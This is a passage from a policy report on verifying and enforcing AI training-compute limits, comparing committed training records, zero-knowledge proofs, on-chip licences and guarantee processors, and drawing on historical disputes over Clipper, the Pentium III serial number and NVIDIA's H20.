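The hashes stored on the chips are a better defence, because those from the two secret months would match nothing in the record. Shavit considered an owner of 100,000 H100s whose chips each save a hash every ten days on average. If the limit were 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching within a month a run at least twice that size. For a limit of about 10²⁵, the inspector would need to examine about 770 chips a year, because a smaller run involves fewer chips.

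A developer could present one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the regulator can regenerate. Committing to the data and settings before training can also make it harder for a developer to invent a record afterwards. But a developer can't do this easily with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data doesn't exist beforehand.

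Nobody has shown that such records are hard enough to forge. Researchers have already fooled earlier schemes that re-ran segments of training, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. Even honest re-runs don't match exactly, because chips round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. The regulator therefore has to accept small differences, which a forger may be able to exploit.

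Developers can remove these differences by fixing the order of every calculation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Fixing the order also reduces storage, since a developer can keep fewer checkpoints and regenerate the others when the regulator asks for them.

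### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would not need a trusted cluster, because the developer's private files would never leave its control. The developer would prove a public statement, such as: "I have a training record that matches the published commitments, follows the declared procedure at every step, and contains fewer than 10²⁶ operations." The record itself stays secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the properties that such a proof needs:

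- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest developer can convince an honest regulator.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating developer with any realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of convincing the regulator.
- Zero knowledge: the regulator learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The formal definition of zero knowledge uses a simulator, a procedure that receives the public statement but not the secret record. If the simulator can produce messages that nobody can distinguish from a real proof, the real proof can't reveal the record.

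The developer first commits to the weights and data, much as it would with hashes. It then translates the training procedure into a circuit, a very long list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. Some equations describe the training, while others add up the operations and compare the total with the limit. The developer fills in the values and computes a proof that they satisfy every equation. The regulator checks the proof, which takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

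Most modern systems can check so much at once because they encode the values as polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the regulator picks a point at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, the probability that two different polynomials match at that point is below 10⁻³¹. Changing one value in the record changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so the check will almost certainly detect a single false step that could have gone unnoticed among 100,000 segments.

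The statement being proved still needs careful wording. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the proof of each step includes a public running total of operations, which a regulator could use to learn the exact amount of compute and follow the run's progress. Keeping the total hidden inside the proof and revealing only whether it exceeds the limit would protect the developer much better.

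Repeated questions can also reveal the total. A regulator who may ask "Was it below X?" for any X can narrow a figure between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ to within 2 per cent in seven questions. The law should therefore fix the limit and let the regulator ask once per run.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

Proofs of inference became much more practical in 2026. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system from 2024, and found that it took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The paper also describes an alternative that commits to the calculation in about 6 milliseconds and checks one path through the network. But this method discloses the weights along that path, so it is less private than a zero-knowledge proof.

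*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. They aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it handled about 110 tokens per second on one H100, using a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and checking a proof took about 17 seconds. According to Solberg, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the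 token that follows it.

Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, which can behave differently from the original. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time on a standard text. The proofs would cover what a company's customers receive only if the company served them the whole-number version.

Training is harder to prove because each step also computes how to adjust the weights. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small image-recognition network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which covers only LoRA fine-tuning, not full training. It takes about 250 seconds per step for a language model with 13 billion parameters, so a million steps would take one GPU about eight years.

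| System | What it proves | Model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One inference | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds |
| Sable | A 4,096-token sequence, without zero knowledge | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | By default, one token after a 1,024-token window | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of inference |
| Kaizen | One training step | Small image network | About 15 minutes |
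| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's test result | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Proving a frontier training run is still far too expensive to be practical. Training a model like Llama 3.1 405B costs roughly $100 million. If proofs of training were as efficient as FlashProve's proofs of inference, proving the run would cost another $7 billion to $9 billion. Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a training proof would multiply the cost by about 500,000, which would bring the cost of this run to about $50 trillion.

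Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid this expense by proving only a sample of the calculations. The developer would train normally while publishing hashes of intermediate results at every step. An auditor would then choose steps and individual numbers within them, and the developer would prove in zero knowledge that it had calculated those numbers correctly. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a block were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would almost certainly reveal an error. The arithmetic is the same as for 300 segments, but the larger sample makes missing the errors much less likely. The auditor would also install devices on the cables between servers to record hashes of the traffic, so that the developer couldn't invent a record of work it never did.

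They estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's training costs and that a working prototype would take about three years. But nobody has tested the complete design, and they list 13 open problems. They consider proving the weight adjustments the riskiest. The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning, training runs across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models. Frontier developers use all three, so a regulator can't yet plan on having this method.

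### Hidden runs and proofs of the wrong property

A developer could prove that one run stayed below the limit while secretly training a larger model in another building. None of the three methods can rule this out from the declared run alone. The regulator also has to know which chips the developer has and what most of them were doing.

But the developer doesn't have to account for every hour. As the billing example showed, 10,000 H100s can perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the developer proves what the chips were doing for 60 per cent of that time, they could have performed at most about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the rest, too few for a run above the limit. An hour counts as explained only if the declared job had the chip to itself, since Kimpson and colleagues showed how much work an operator can hide alongside another job. Larger developers would have to explain more of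 their chips' time, about 94 per cent for a developer with 100,000 chips.

Chips that the regulator doesn't know about are harder to deal with. Shavit proposes an international directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many of them without the security features his plan needs. These chips will matter less as they age, but until then regulators can't use a directory of new chips to rule out a hidden training run on old ones.

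A proof can also be valid but establish something other than what the law requires. FlashProve shows that a particular model produced a reply, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify that companies obey rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs could show that a company is serving the model an outside evaluator tested rather than a newer one, but they can't show how much compute went into training that model.

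zkLLMPoT has the same limitation despite its name, which stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The developer first commits to a finished model, and then the auditor chooses test questions. The developer proves the score without revealing the weights. This would be useful if the law required a safety test, since the developer couldn't adjust the model after seeing the questions. But two models can get the same score after very different amounts of training, so the score doesn't prove that either stayed below a compute limit.

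The law has to define how to count the computation used to train a model before anyone builds a system to prove the total. A developer may start from an older model's weights or train on text that another model wrote. If the law doesn't specify whether the earlier computation counts, a valid proof could support a total that leaves out most of the computation.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the regulator learns | Cost | Maturity | Who or what it must trust |
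|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Which program counted, and whether the total was below the limit | Low once the hardware exists | On sale for single machines; a proposal for counting across clusters | Chip maker, counting program, tamper protection |
| Committed training records | Hashes, and whether the samples and total passed | Storage, plus 0.3 to 30 per cent of the run in the examples above | Design with unsolved forgery problems | Trusted cluster, software on the chips |
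| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole run | Only that the statement is true | At least dozens of times the training cost | Prototypes for inference and single training steps | Mathematical assumptions, proof software |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps | Hashes, and whether the samples passed | Estimated at 2 to 10 per cent of training, plus the proofs | Untested design | Proof software, devices that record network traffic |

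Mathematics reduces the need to trust people but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify FlashProve's protocol. But Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. A regulator would still need independent experts to read the code.

Remote attestation, backed by inspections of randomly chosen chips, is the most realistic choice for a law that takes effect soon. It requires more trust than the other methods, but a domestic regulator may already trust the chip maker, and a developer would face prosecution if an inspector found tampering. Rival states can't rely on either condition, so they have the most to gain from better proofs.

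Developers should also start committing to their training records now, even though the methods for checking them are immature, because they can't create a trustworthy record afterwards if they save none during training. Shavit suggests that responsible companies could already publish hashes of the records of their large runs. If the regulator later doubts a run, it can choose segments for the developer to repeat or, once the technology is ready, to prove in zero knowledge.

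## Enforcing limits on the chip instead of reporting its use

Even with a perfectly private proof, a regulator learns about a training run only after the developer has carried it out. A chip could instead stop at the limit and report nothing. The manufacturer would put the rule into the chip's firmware (the built-in code that controls the chip), along with a counter and a public key that identifies who may change the rule. A feature called secure boot prevents the chip from starting unless its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Rollback protection keeps the owner from reinstalling an older version that lacks the rule. In 2021, NVIDIA similarly restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips.

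The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed such controls, which it called "on-chip governance mechanisms", as an alternative to ever broader export controls, which are hard to enforce and may alienate partner countries. On-chip controls appeal on privacy grounds because they do not require a central record of use, but the drawback is that somebody has to hold the key to them.

### Operating licences

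Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a licence from a regulator:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator signs a small file containing that number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock).
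3. The owner loads the file, and the chip checks the signature, its own number and whether this licence is newer than the last one.
4. The chip counts down the allowance as it runs and halts at zero until it receives another licence.

An H100 runs at a little under 2 billion cycles per second, so this licence would last about six days. The owner can deliver it on a memory stick to a chip with no internet connection.

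Only the identification number has to lethe chip. But an owner could stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that owners prove they have used up their old licences before they get more. That proof is a usage record, because it shows roughly how long each chip ran. Licences that expire on a calendar date would avoid this, since idle and busy chips would need renewal on the same day. However, the chip would need a clock that its owner can't alter.

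The regulator signs the licences with its key, while the manufacturer uses a separate key to sign the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. The manufacturer could therefore transfer control of the chips to another regulator, and a government could pressure it to do so.

An attacker might bypass the firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. To prevent this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across each chip. Each circuit would block an essential function, such as addition or data routing, unless there is a recent licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip, yet 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Their allowances would reset to zero whenever the power goes off, so the owner would have to send a new request, made up of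 random numbers, after every restart. The regulator's public key would be built into the circuits, so nobody could replace it, even if someone stole the matching secret key.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that firmware licensing could reach chips within a year. In April 2026 Ansari still rated built-in off-switches as needing research and development. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on its chips.

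### Limits on linked chips

Large training runs need chips that exchange data quickly, so limiting the links between chips can restrict training without counting operations. In the simplest version, a "fixed set", each chip has fast links only to a group chosen in advance. Ansari describes a proposal to keep traffic outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, one link would need 13.5 minutes to send the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model, compared with about a second at the 900 gigabytes per second available inside an H100 server. The chips send no information to a regulator, but nobody can change the group's membership, which is a problem for an owner who needs to replace a broken chip.

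An adjustable cap is more flexible. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out a procedure that could enforce one:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. A security processor beside each chip obtains the public keys of the permitted chips, either from an outside authority or from a table stored locally.
3. The processor creates a key for the session and sends it, encrypted, only to those chips.
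4. Other chips can't decrypt the traffic, so they can't join the cluster.

An outside authority that issues the keys receives a map of every cluster before work begins, much like a central register. A local table avoids this. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator or other trusted body can raise or lower the cap, and chips above a lowered cap automatically limit or cut their links.

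Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative and notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A few tampered chips could also connect groups of chips, and a cap does little to restrict inference because inference is easy to split.

### A processor that checks the work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are the sealed processors that Petrie and colleagues proposed for certifying compute totals. They could also block work that breaks a rule. The "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect everything that goes in or out. Petrie and Aarne's method of counting operations could enforce a limit of 10²⁶ as follows:

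1. The operator restarts the chips, which clears their memory and sets their counts to zero.
2. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its processor attaches a log of the operations behind that data, listed by source. The receiving processor keeps the highest figure for each source, so it doesn't count the same work twice.
4. If the total behind a model would exceed 10²⁶, the processors block further training.

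Even with a million sources, the log would take only about 30 megabytes. To stop a developer from reloading a half-trained model as if it were new data, an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or the processors could accept only data whose hash had been recorded at least three months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations by repeated restarts would then take at least 30 months. The delay would also inconvenience honest developers who wanted to train on recent data.

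The processors send nothing to a regulator unless the owner agrees or the law requires it. They accept new rules only if an agreed number of parties have signed them. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that owners have to install the next set. A chip without current rules would shut down or switch to a restricted mode.

David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, hoped that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip can't detect whether someone searching for software flaws intends to fix or exploit them, so some rules need outside information. Early tamper protection will also require occasional inspections, and inspectors need a list of owners and locations, which is part of the central record Dalrymple hoped to avoid.

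Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that add-on processors could be in use within two to four years if integration was easy. They estimated that building them into new chips, and waiting for those chips to replace older ones in frontier development, would take about four to eight years. Ansari still found no finished design in 2026. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes enforcement mechanisms as mostly policy proposals. It argues for limiting chips only when needed, because a full shutdown would also disrupt other work on the same system.

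### Surveillance compared with remote control

With expiring licences, an official can stop a company by not renewing its licence, without the fine, court order or similar step that an official with only a register would need. A refusal can look like a backlog, and the company may have no decision to appeal against. A strike or computer failure at the licensing office could also halt data centres, even if the office is honest.

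Users abroad are especially exposed because they can't vote in the country that holds the key. Ansari warns that remote disablement creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will reject. A government could win concessions in an unrelated trade dispute just by threatening to disable another country's chips. China has already questioned NVIDIA about suspected kill switches, which the company denies building.

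Sharing control among states creates a different danger. One state could secretly learn to bypass the controls on its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that everyone else's chips need (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

Remote control also makes a security breach more damaging. Someone who copies a licensing key can unlock any number of smuggled chips, whereas copying a register reveals trade secrets. An attacker who destroys every copy of the key can permanently disable every chip that depends on it. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days so that operators have time to restore a lost connection.

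Surveillance is worse in one respect, which is that it can stay secret. A company notices when its chips stop, but it may never learn that an official passed its usage figures to a competitor. Such a leak also can't be undone, whereas a regulator can restore a licence. A developer might therefore reasonably prefer licensing to a register. A hospital that runs diagnostic software on rented chips would probably choose the register, since it loses little if an official knows how many chips it rents.

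Licensing doesn't fully replace surveillance, because a regulator has to decide who should get a licence. Petrie suggests that applications could ask who owns the chips, what they are for and where they are. Few applicants could refuse to answer if their machines would otherwise stop. A rule that applies to all chips requires no such questions and makes it harder to single out one user, though Aarne and Petrie note that a majority of states could still write a rule against a type of chip used mainly by one country.

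Proponents of on-chip limits answer fears of abuse by arguing that governments will adopt such a system only if they consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some oversight anyway. Enforcing limits on the chip might then be more private than reporting its use. But hardware takes years to replace, so the controls would have to be in place before anyone knew whether they were needed. A government could then use them for much weaker reasons.

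### What the safeguards leave unsolved

Publishing the design would let outsiders search it for hidden monitoring. Inspectors would still have to take sample chips apart to check that the factory followed the design. Experts can also miss deliberate flaws in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards. Publishing the design also would not stop a regulator from abusing a power that the design gives it.

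Another safeguard is to require several parties to sign each licence. If *n* parties hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge a licence, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties must refuse to sign before a chip stops. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* makes forgery harder but lets fewer parties stop the chip. With five parties, raising the requirement from two signatures to four means a thief needs four keys instead of two, but the number of refusals needed to stop the chip falls from four to two.

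Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, which would protect users well but mean that a smuggler needed only one sympathetic government. They would require every party to approve new rules, so the party most tolerant of risk would decide how strict the rules are. A majority could extend the old rules during a disagreement to keep chips from shutting down. None of these arrangements protects a small country that has no key, and extra signatures add little if all the signers answer to the same government.

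Fixing the rules at sale prevents anyone from tightening them later. A less strict approach guarantees owners only a minimum level of use, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. Without a licence, a chip would still work in small clusters or run models that authorities had irrevocably approved, so the hospital could keep using its diagnostic software. But nobody could force owners to repair a flaw in this guaranteed mode. A fixed training limit would also become outdated as developers learned to build more capable models with the same compute. Allowing updates while banning abusive ones would require defining abuse precisely in code, which Petrie and colleagues consider infeasible for early versions.

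Owners could also bind their chips to a rule for a set period and prove to others that they had done so. Rival developers could use such commitments to slow down together without giving a regulator any new power, but the commitments would not restrain a developer who declined to take part.

### One training limit, enforced two ways

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s to run a chatbot, and the law requires approval to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At their theoretical maximum of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could reach that total in 29 days.

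Under a reporting rule, the provider would then notify the regulator, which would ask the company what it had been doing. The chatbot would keep running in the meantime. If the company had trained a forbidden model, the regulator would probably find out too late to prevent it.

Under licensing, the regulator could give each chip four licences of 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for about 26 days, without asking about the work, because the chips could perform at most 9 × 10²⁵ operations with them. But a count of clock cycles doesn't show whether the chips are running a chatbot or training a model, so the regulator would have to ask before it issued a fifth licence. It would ask the same question under reporting, but under licensing the chips would stop if the answer came late. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, each day of waiting would cost the company almost $1 million.

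| | Reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator learns | Company, parent, range of operations, answers to its questions | Chip numbers, licences issued, answers to its questions |
| What the regulator can do | Investigate, fine, seek a court order | Also stop the chips by withholding a licence |
| What the provider learns | What it needs for billing | The same, plus when licences run out |
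| What the company can do | Keep working while it answers or appeals | Work only until its licences run out |
| What a thief could do with the regulator's files or keys | Expose customers | Unlock smuggled chips; disable lawful ones by destroying the keys |

A guarantee processor would suit this company much better, because it would count training separately and not affect the chatbot. The simpler licences could be available sooner, but under them the company would disclose about as much as it would under reporting and would also lose control of its machines.

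The case for licensing is stronger when nobody would file a report, as with smuggled chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorisation to supplement export controls, but accepts that it would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not eliminate them. Lawful buyers abroad would need the same licences, so such a scheme should at least guarantee them a minimum level of use that no government can withdraw. Reporting is the better choice for a domestic company that the regulator can already question and fine.

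## Anticipating public rejection of identifiers and built-in controls

A control built into a chip achieves nothing if customers refuse to buy the chip, as they have before. In the 1990s, public protest helped end a US government encryption chip and a serial number in Intel's processors. Intel later put a far more powerful component in most PCs and met much less resistance. The dispute extended to AI chips in 2025, when China questioned NVIDIA about hidden tracking and shut-off functions.

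### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. Officials worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a substitute that investigators could decrypt, called the Clipper chip. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how this system, known as key escrow, was meant to work:

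1. Each chip had its own secret key. The government kept a copy, split into two shares in two separate databases.
2. Before a call, the chips sent a "law enforcement access field". It contained the sender's serial number, a checksum, and the temporary key for that call, encrypted with the chip's secret key.
3. Investigators with a wiretap order recorded the call and read the serial number from the field.
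4. They gave the number to the two agencies, combined the shares and decrypted the call.

In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the White House called the scheme voluntary, said openly that it was meant to preserve wiretaps, and promised that two independent bodies would hold the keys. In its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), it named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury as the key holders, both of which answered to the president.

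The scheme was also less voluntary than it sounded, because companies needed an arms-control licence to export strong encryption but would be able to sell Clipper products in most countries. Supporters of chip tracking hope for a similar bargain today.

Critics asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had said it could break, and how officials would protect the key databases. They also expected foreign customers to avoid equipment whose keys the US government held. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans, 80 per cent opposed the chip once they had heard about it, according to a 1994 article quoted in *Quote of the day* (Huffman, 2008). More than 47,000 people signed a petition against the plan, as Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility announced in *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*.

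Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that users could have the encryption without the wiretap access. A receiving chip checked the access field before decrypting anything. But it didn't have the sender's secret key, so it could test only the field's 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields on their own chip until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and send that one. The receiving chip would accept it, but it would contain nothing investigators could use.

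NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that nobody had to use it. By 1996 Clipper was defunct, and AT&T was the only company that had made a full product with it.

Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. The key database was an attractive target, and Clipper needed special hardware at a time when software was making encryption almost free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that industry's warning of harm to American technology companies' growth abroad was decisive. Public anger probably mattered less than the prospect of lost sales.

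The harm that officials predicted was slow to arrive. US investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence, because they could usually get the same words from a computer at one end. (Encrypted messaging apps were not yet common.)

### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III would carry a unique 96-bit serial number, which any program on the computer could read. Intel said the number would make online purchases safer and help companies keep track of their PCs. Privacy groups thought it could be used to track people across the internet. Every website could request the same serial number, whereas a cookie is useful only to the site that set it. In the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), an ACLU official compared the serial number to a Social Security number.

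On 25 January three privacy groups announced a boycott. Intel had planned to leave the number on by default but reversed this the same day, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). The ACLU and its allies still objected, writing to Intel three days later that the number was a threat "whether the default is on or off". They feared that websites would begin to require it.

The off switch didn't work reliably either. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, pointed out that Intel's control program ran only once Windows was starting, so other software could read the serial number first. About seven weeks after Intel's announcement, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), which sold privacy software, demonstrated a small program that copied the number into a cookie while Intel's program showed the number as switched off.

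Two American groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments, Tech Monitor reported. Intel had presented the number as a commercial feature, but in Europe it soon raised suspicions of American spying. Leprévost (1999), in *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance*, advised the European Parliament to ask the NSA and the FBI what part they had played in creating the number. If an expert inquiry justified it, Parliament could then consider legal measures to keep such chips out of Europeans' computers.

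Intel left the processor serial number out of its next chip in 2000. In *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000), an Intel source said the gains didn't outweigh the "bad rep". Intel officially denied that privacy groups had forced the decision, according to *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (The Register, 2000). The denial may be partly true, since Intel had little reason to defend a feature that hardly anyone wanted. Microsoft had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

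### Management engines

Most Intel chipsets since 2008 have contained the Management Engine, a small separate computer with direct access to the machine's memory, screen, keyboard and network. AMD has built a comparable security processor into its chips since about 2013. Both help the machine start securely, and Intel's can also let a company's IT staff control its PCs remotely. Intel keeps the engine's code secret and signs it, so owners can't replace it. Intel also offers no supported way to switch the whole engine off. AMD has refused requests to publish its security processor's code.

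In May 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw in Intel's remote-management software that let attackers bypass the password and take over a PC. The flaw mainly affected machines where someone had set up remote management. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked Intel to document its Management Engine, let customers audit the code and give them a way to disable it. EFF also objected that other modules could track or wipe a laptop to protect against theft, which some owners might want, without Intel letting them choose.

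Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies later found an undocumented setting that limits the engine. Intel said it had added the setting for equipment makers whose customers were evaluating a US government security programme, and that it did not officially support its use, according to Notebookcheck's *Eureka! The Intel Management Engine can finally be disabled*. Ordinary buyers had no such option, but the engine never provoked a consumer boycott like the one in 1999, and Intel kept it.

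### The H20 dispute

In mid-July 2025, the Trump administration let NVIDIA resume selling the H20, an AI chip made to comply with US export limits, to China. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA denied that anyone could access or control its chips remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

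NVIDIA gave a longer answer on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post published in English and Chinese. The company argued that a hard-wired control creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and it cited Clipper as the historical proof. It did not object to optional monitoring software that the user controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that NVIDIA also urged American policymakers to abandon hardware tracking and disabling features.

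NVIDIA's conduct doesn't entirely fit this position. Its 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining were built-in limits, and it now requires overseas cloud companies to use tracking software.

Chinese state media connected the dispute to the Chip Security Act, the American bill on location checks. CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* said the bill included a remote kill switch. The 2025 text didn't require one, though officials could have added one later. The article also claimed that Washington had wanted Clipper in "all electronic devices", but Clipper was a voluntary standard for telephones and modems.

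*Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion piece by Durdu for the same broadcaster, described the bill more accurately. It argued that American officials already hide trackers in some shipments, so they can enforce export controls without putting surveillance in the chip. It also reported that the authorities had summoned ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain their H20 purchases. Outlets linked to the regulator had called the chip technologically inferior and bad for the environment, as well as unsafe. The first two complaints are unrelated to backdoors, so China may also have wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the American proposals gave the regulator a plausible argument before anyone had built the controls they described.

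### Why some features survived

| | Clipper | Pentium III number | Management engines | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Telephones, later computer cards | PCs | Mostly PCs | Data-centre chips |
| Default | On in every Clipper device | On in the first plan, then off | On, with no supported off switch | NVIDIA denies that the functions exist |
| Who held the keys | Two US government agencies | No keys: any program could read the number | Intel or AMD, which sign the code | Nobody, according to NVIDIA |
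| Stated purpose | Private calls that police could still tap | Online security, keeping track of PCs | Secure start-up, remote management | None for the alleged functions |
| Outside inspection | Secret cipher, but researchers could test the chips | Researchers could test the off switch | Secret code | Buyers can test chips but not see the full design |

The outcomes depended more on whether buyers had an alternative than on whether a technology's purpose was clearly stated or its code was secret. Clipper failed despite its clearly stated purpose, and people who wanted private communications could use encryption software instead. In 1999, most readers who answered an informal poll by The Scoop, a computer column, vowed to buy AMD-based PCs next unless Intel removed the processor serial number or let them disable it in hardware. Management processors survived despite their secret code, and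 once both Intel and AMD had them, customers who disliked them had almost no alternative.

Buyers have also accepted many identifiers. Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its workstation processors when the Pentium III protest began, according to The Newtown Bee's coverage at the time. Kuhn (1999), a computer scientist who couldn't understand the objections, observed that software could already uniquely identify a PC by combining the serial numbers of its other parts.

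Every mobile phone has a serial number too, which networks use to recognise the handset and block it if it is stolen. This number is arguably more revealing than Intel's, because the network also knows roughly where the phone is. But owners benefit from it, and in 2019 Google stopped ordinary Android apps from reading it.

Trusted platform modules, the security chips in most modern PCs, contain a unique key. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the industry group whose technology Intel recommended when it dropped its processor serial number, developed them. The specification is public, and a module can sign with different keys for different purposes, which makes it harder for two websites to recognise the same machine. Some people accept the modules only because Microsoft requires one for Windows 11.

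### What carries over to data-centre chips

The fear of being tracked across the internet mostly doesn't apply to AI chips in data centres. Operators already record serial numbers for repairs, and a number shared by a server's thousands of users doesn't reveal what any of them read. CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reports that Intel said the default setting for that chip's serial number was not an issue for corporate users. A location check only lets another party use an identifier that AI chips already have. A law that extended the check to gaming cards in people's homes would revive the fear, which would be more justified there.

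Intel's first concession, switching the serial number off by default, would not work for export enforcement because a smuggler would leave the check off. A compulsory scheme also can't rely on NIST's defence that nobody has to take part. The public will trust it only if it does very little, and the maker has to expect outsiders to test that limit as quickly as they tested Intel's switch.

A customer in Malaysia has as much reason to distrust an American licensing key for AI chips today as a European telephone buyer had to distrust Clipper's American-held keys in 1993. Location checks largely avoid this problem, because verifying a chip's signature requires only a public key and gives nobody power over the chip. Operating licences and remote limits still have it, even if two American agencies share the key as they did for Clipper.

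Consulting researchers early takes less effort than dealing with public rejection later. Gladman had no objection in principle to a processor serial number but objected to Intel imposing one without asking. The NSA gave Blaze a sample card and permission to publish, but only after the government had announced the scheme, so the flaw he found became front-page news instead of being corrected in a draft. Chip makers could give researchers, including foreign ones, samples and documentation before a control becomes compulsory.

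The US government could also apply the same checks to American data centres. Foreign buyers who know that Intel made a special setting for a US government programme may wonder what American customers can switch off. Equal treatment would address that suspicion, but it would extend monitoring to many operators who are unlikely to smuggle anything. Publishing the design and letting foreign customers verify it intrudes less on privacy. This wouldn't satisfy a government determined to favour its own chip makers, but it could persuade a cloud company in Malaysia without that motive.

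## Staying within US constitutional and statutory limits

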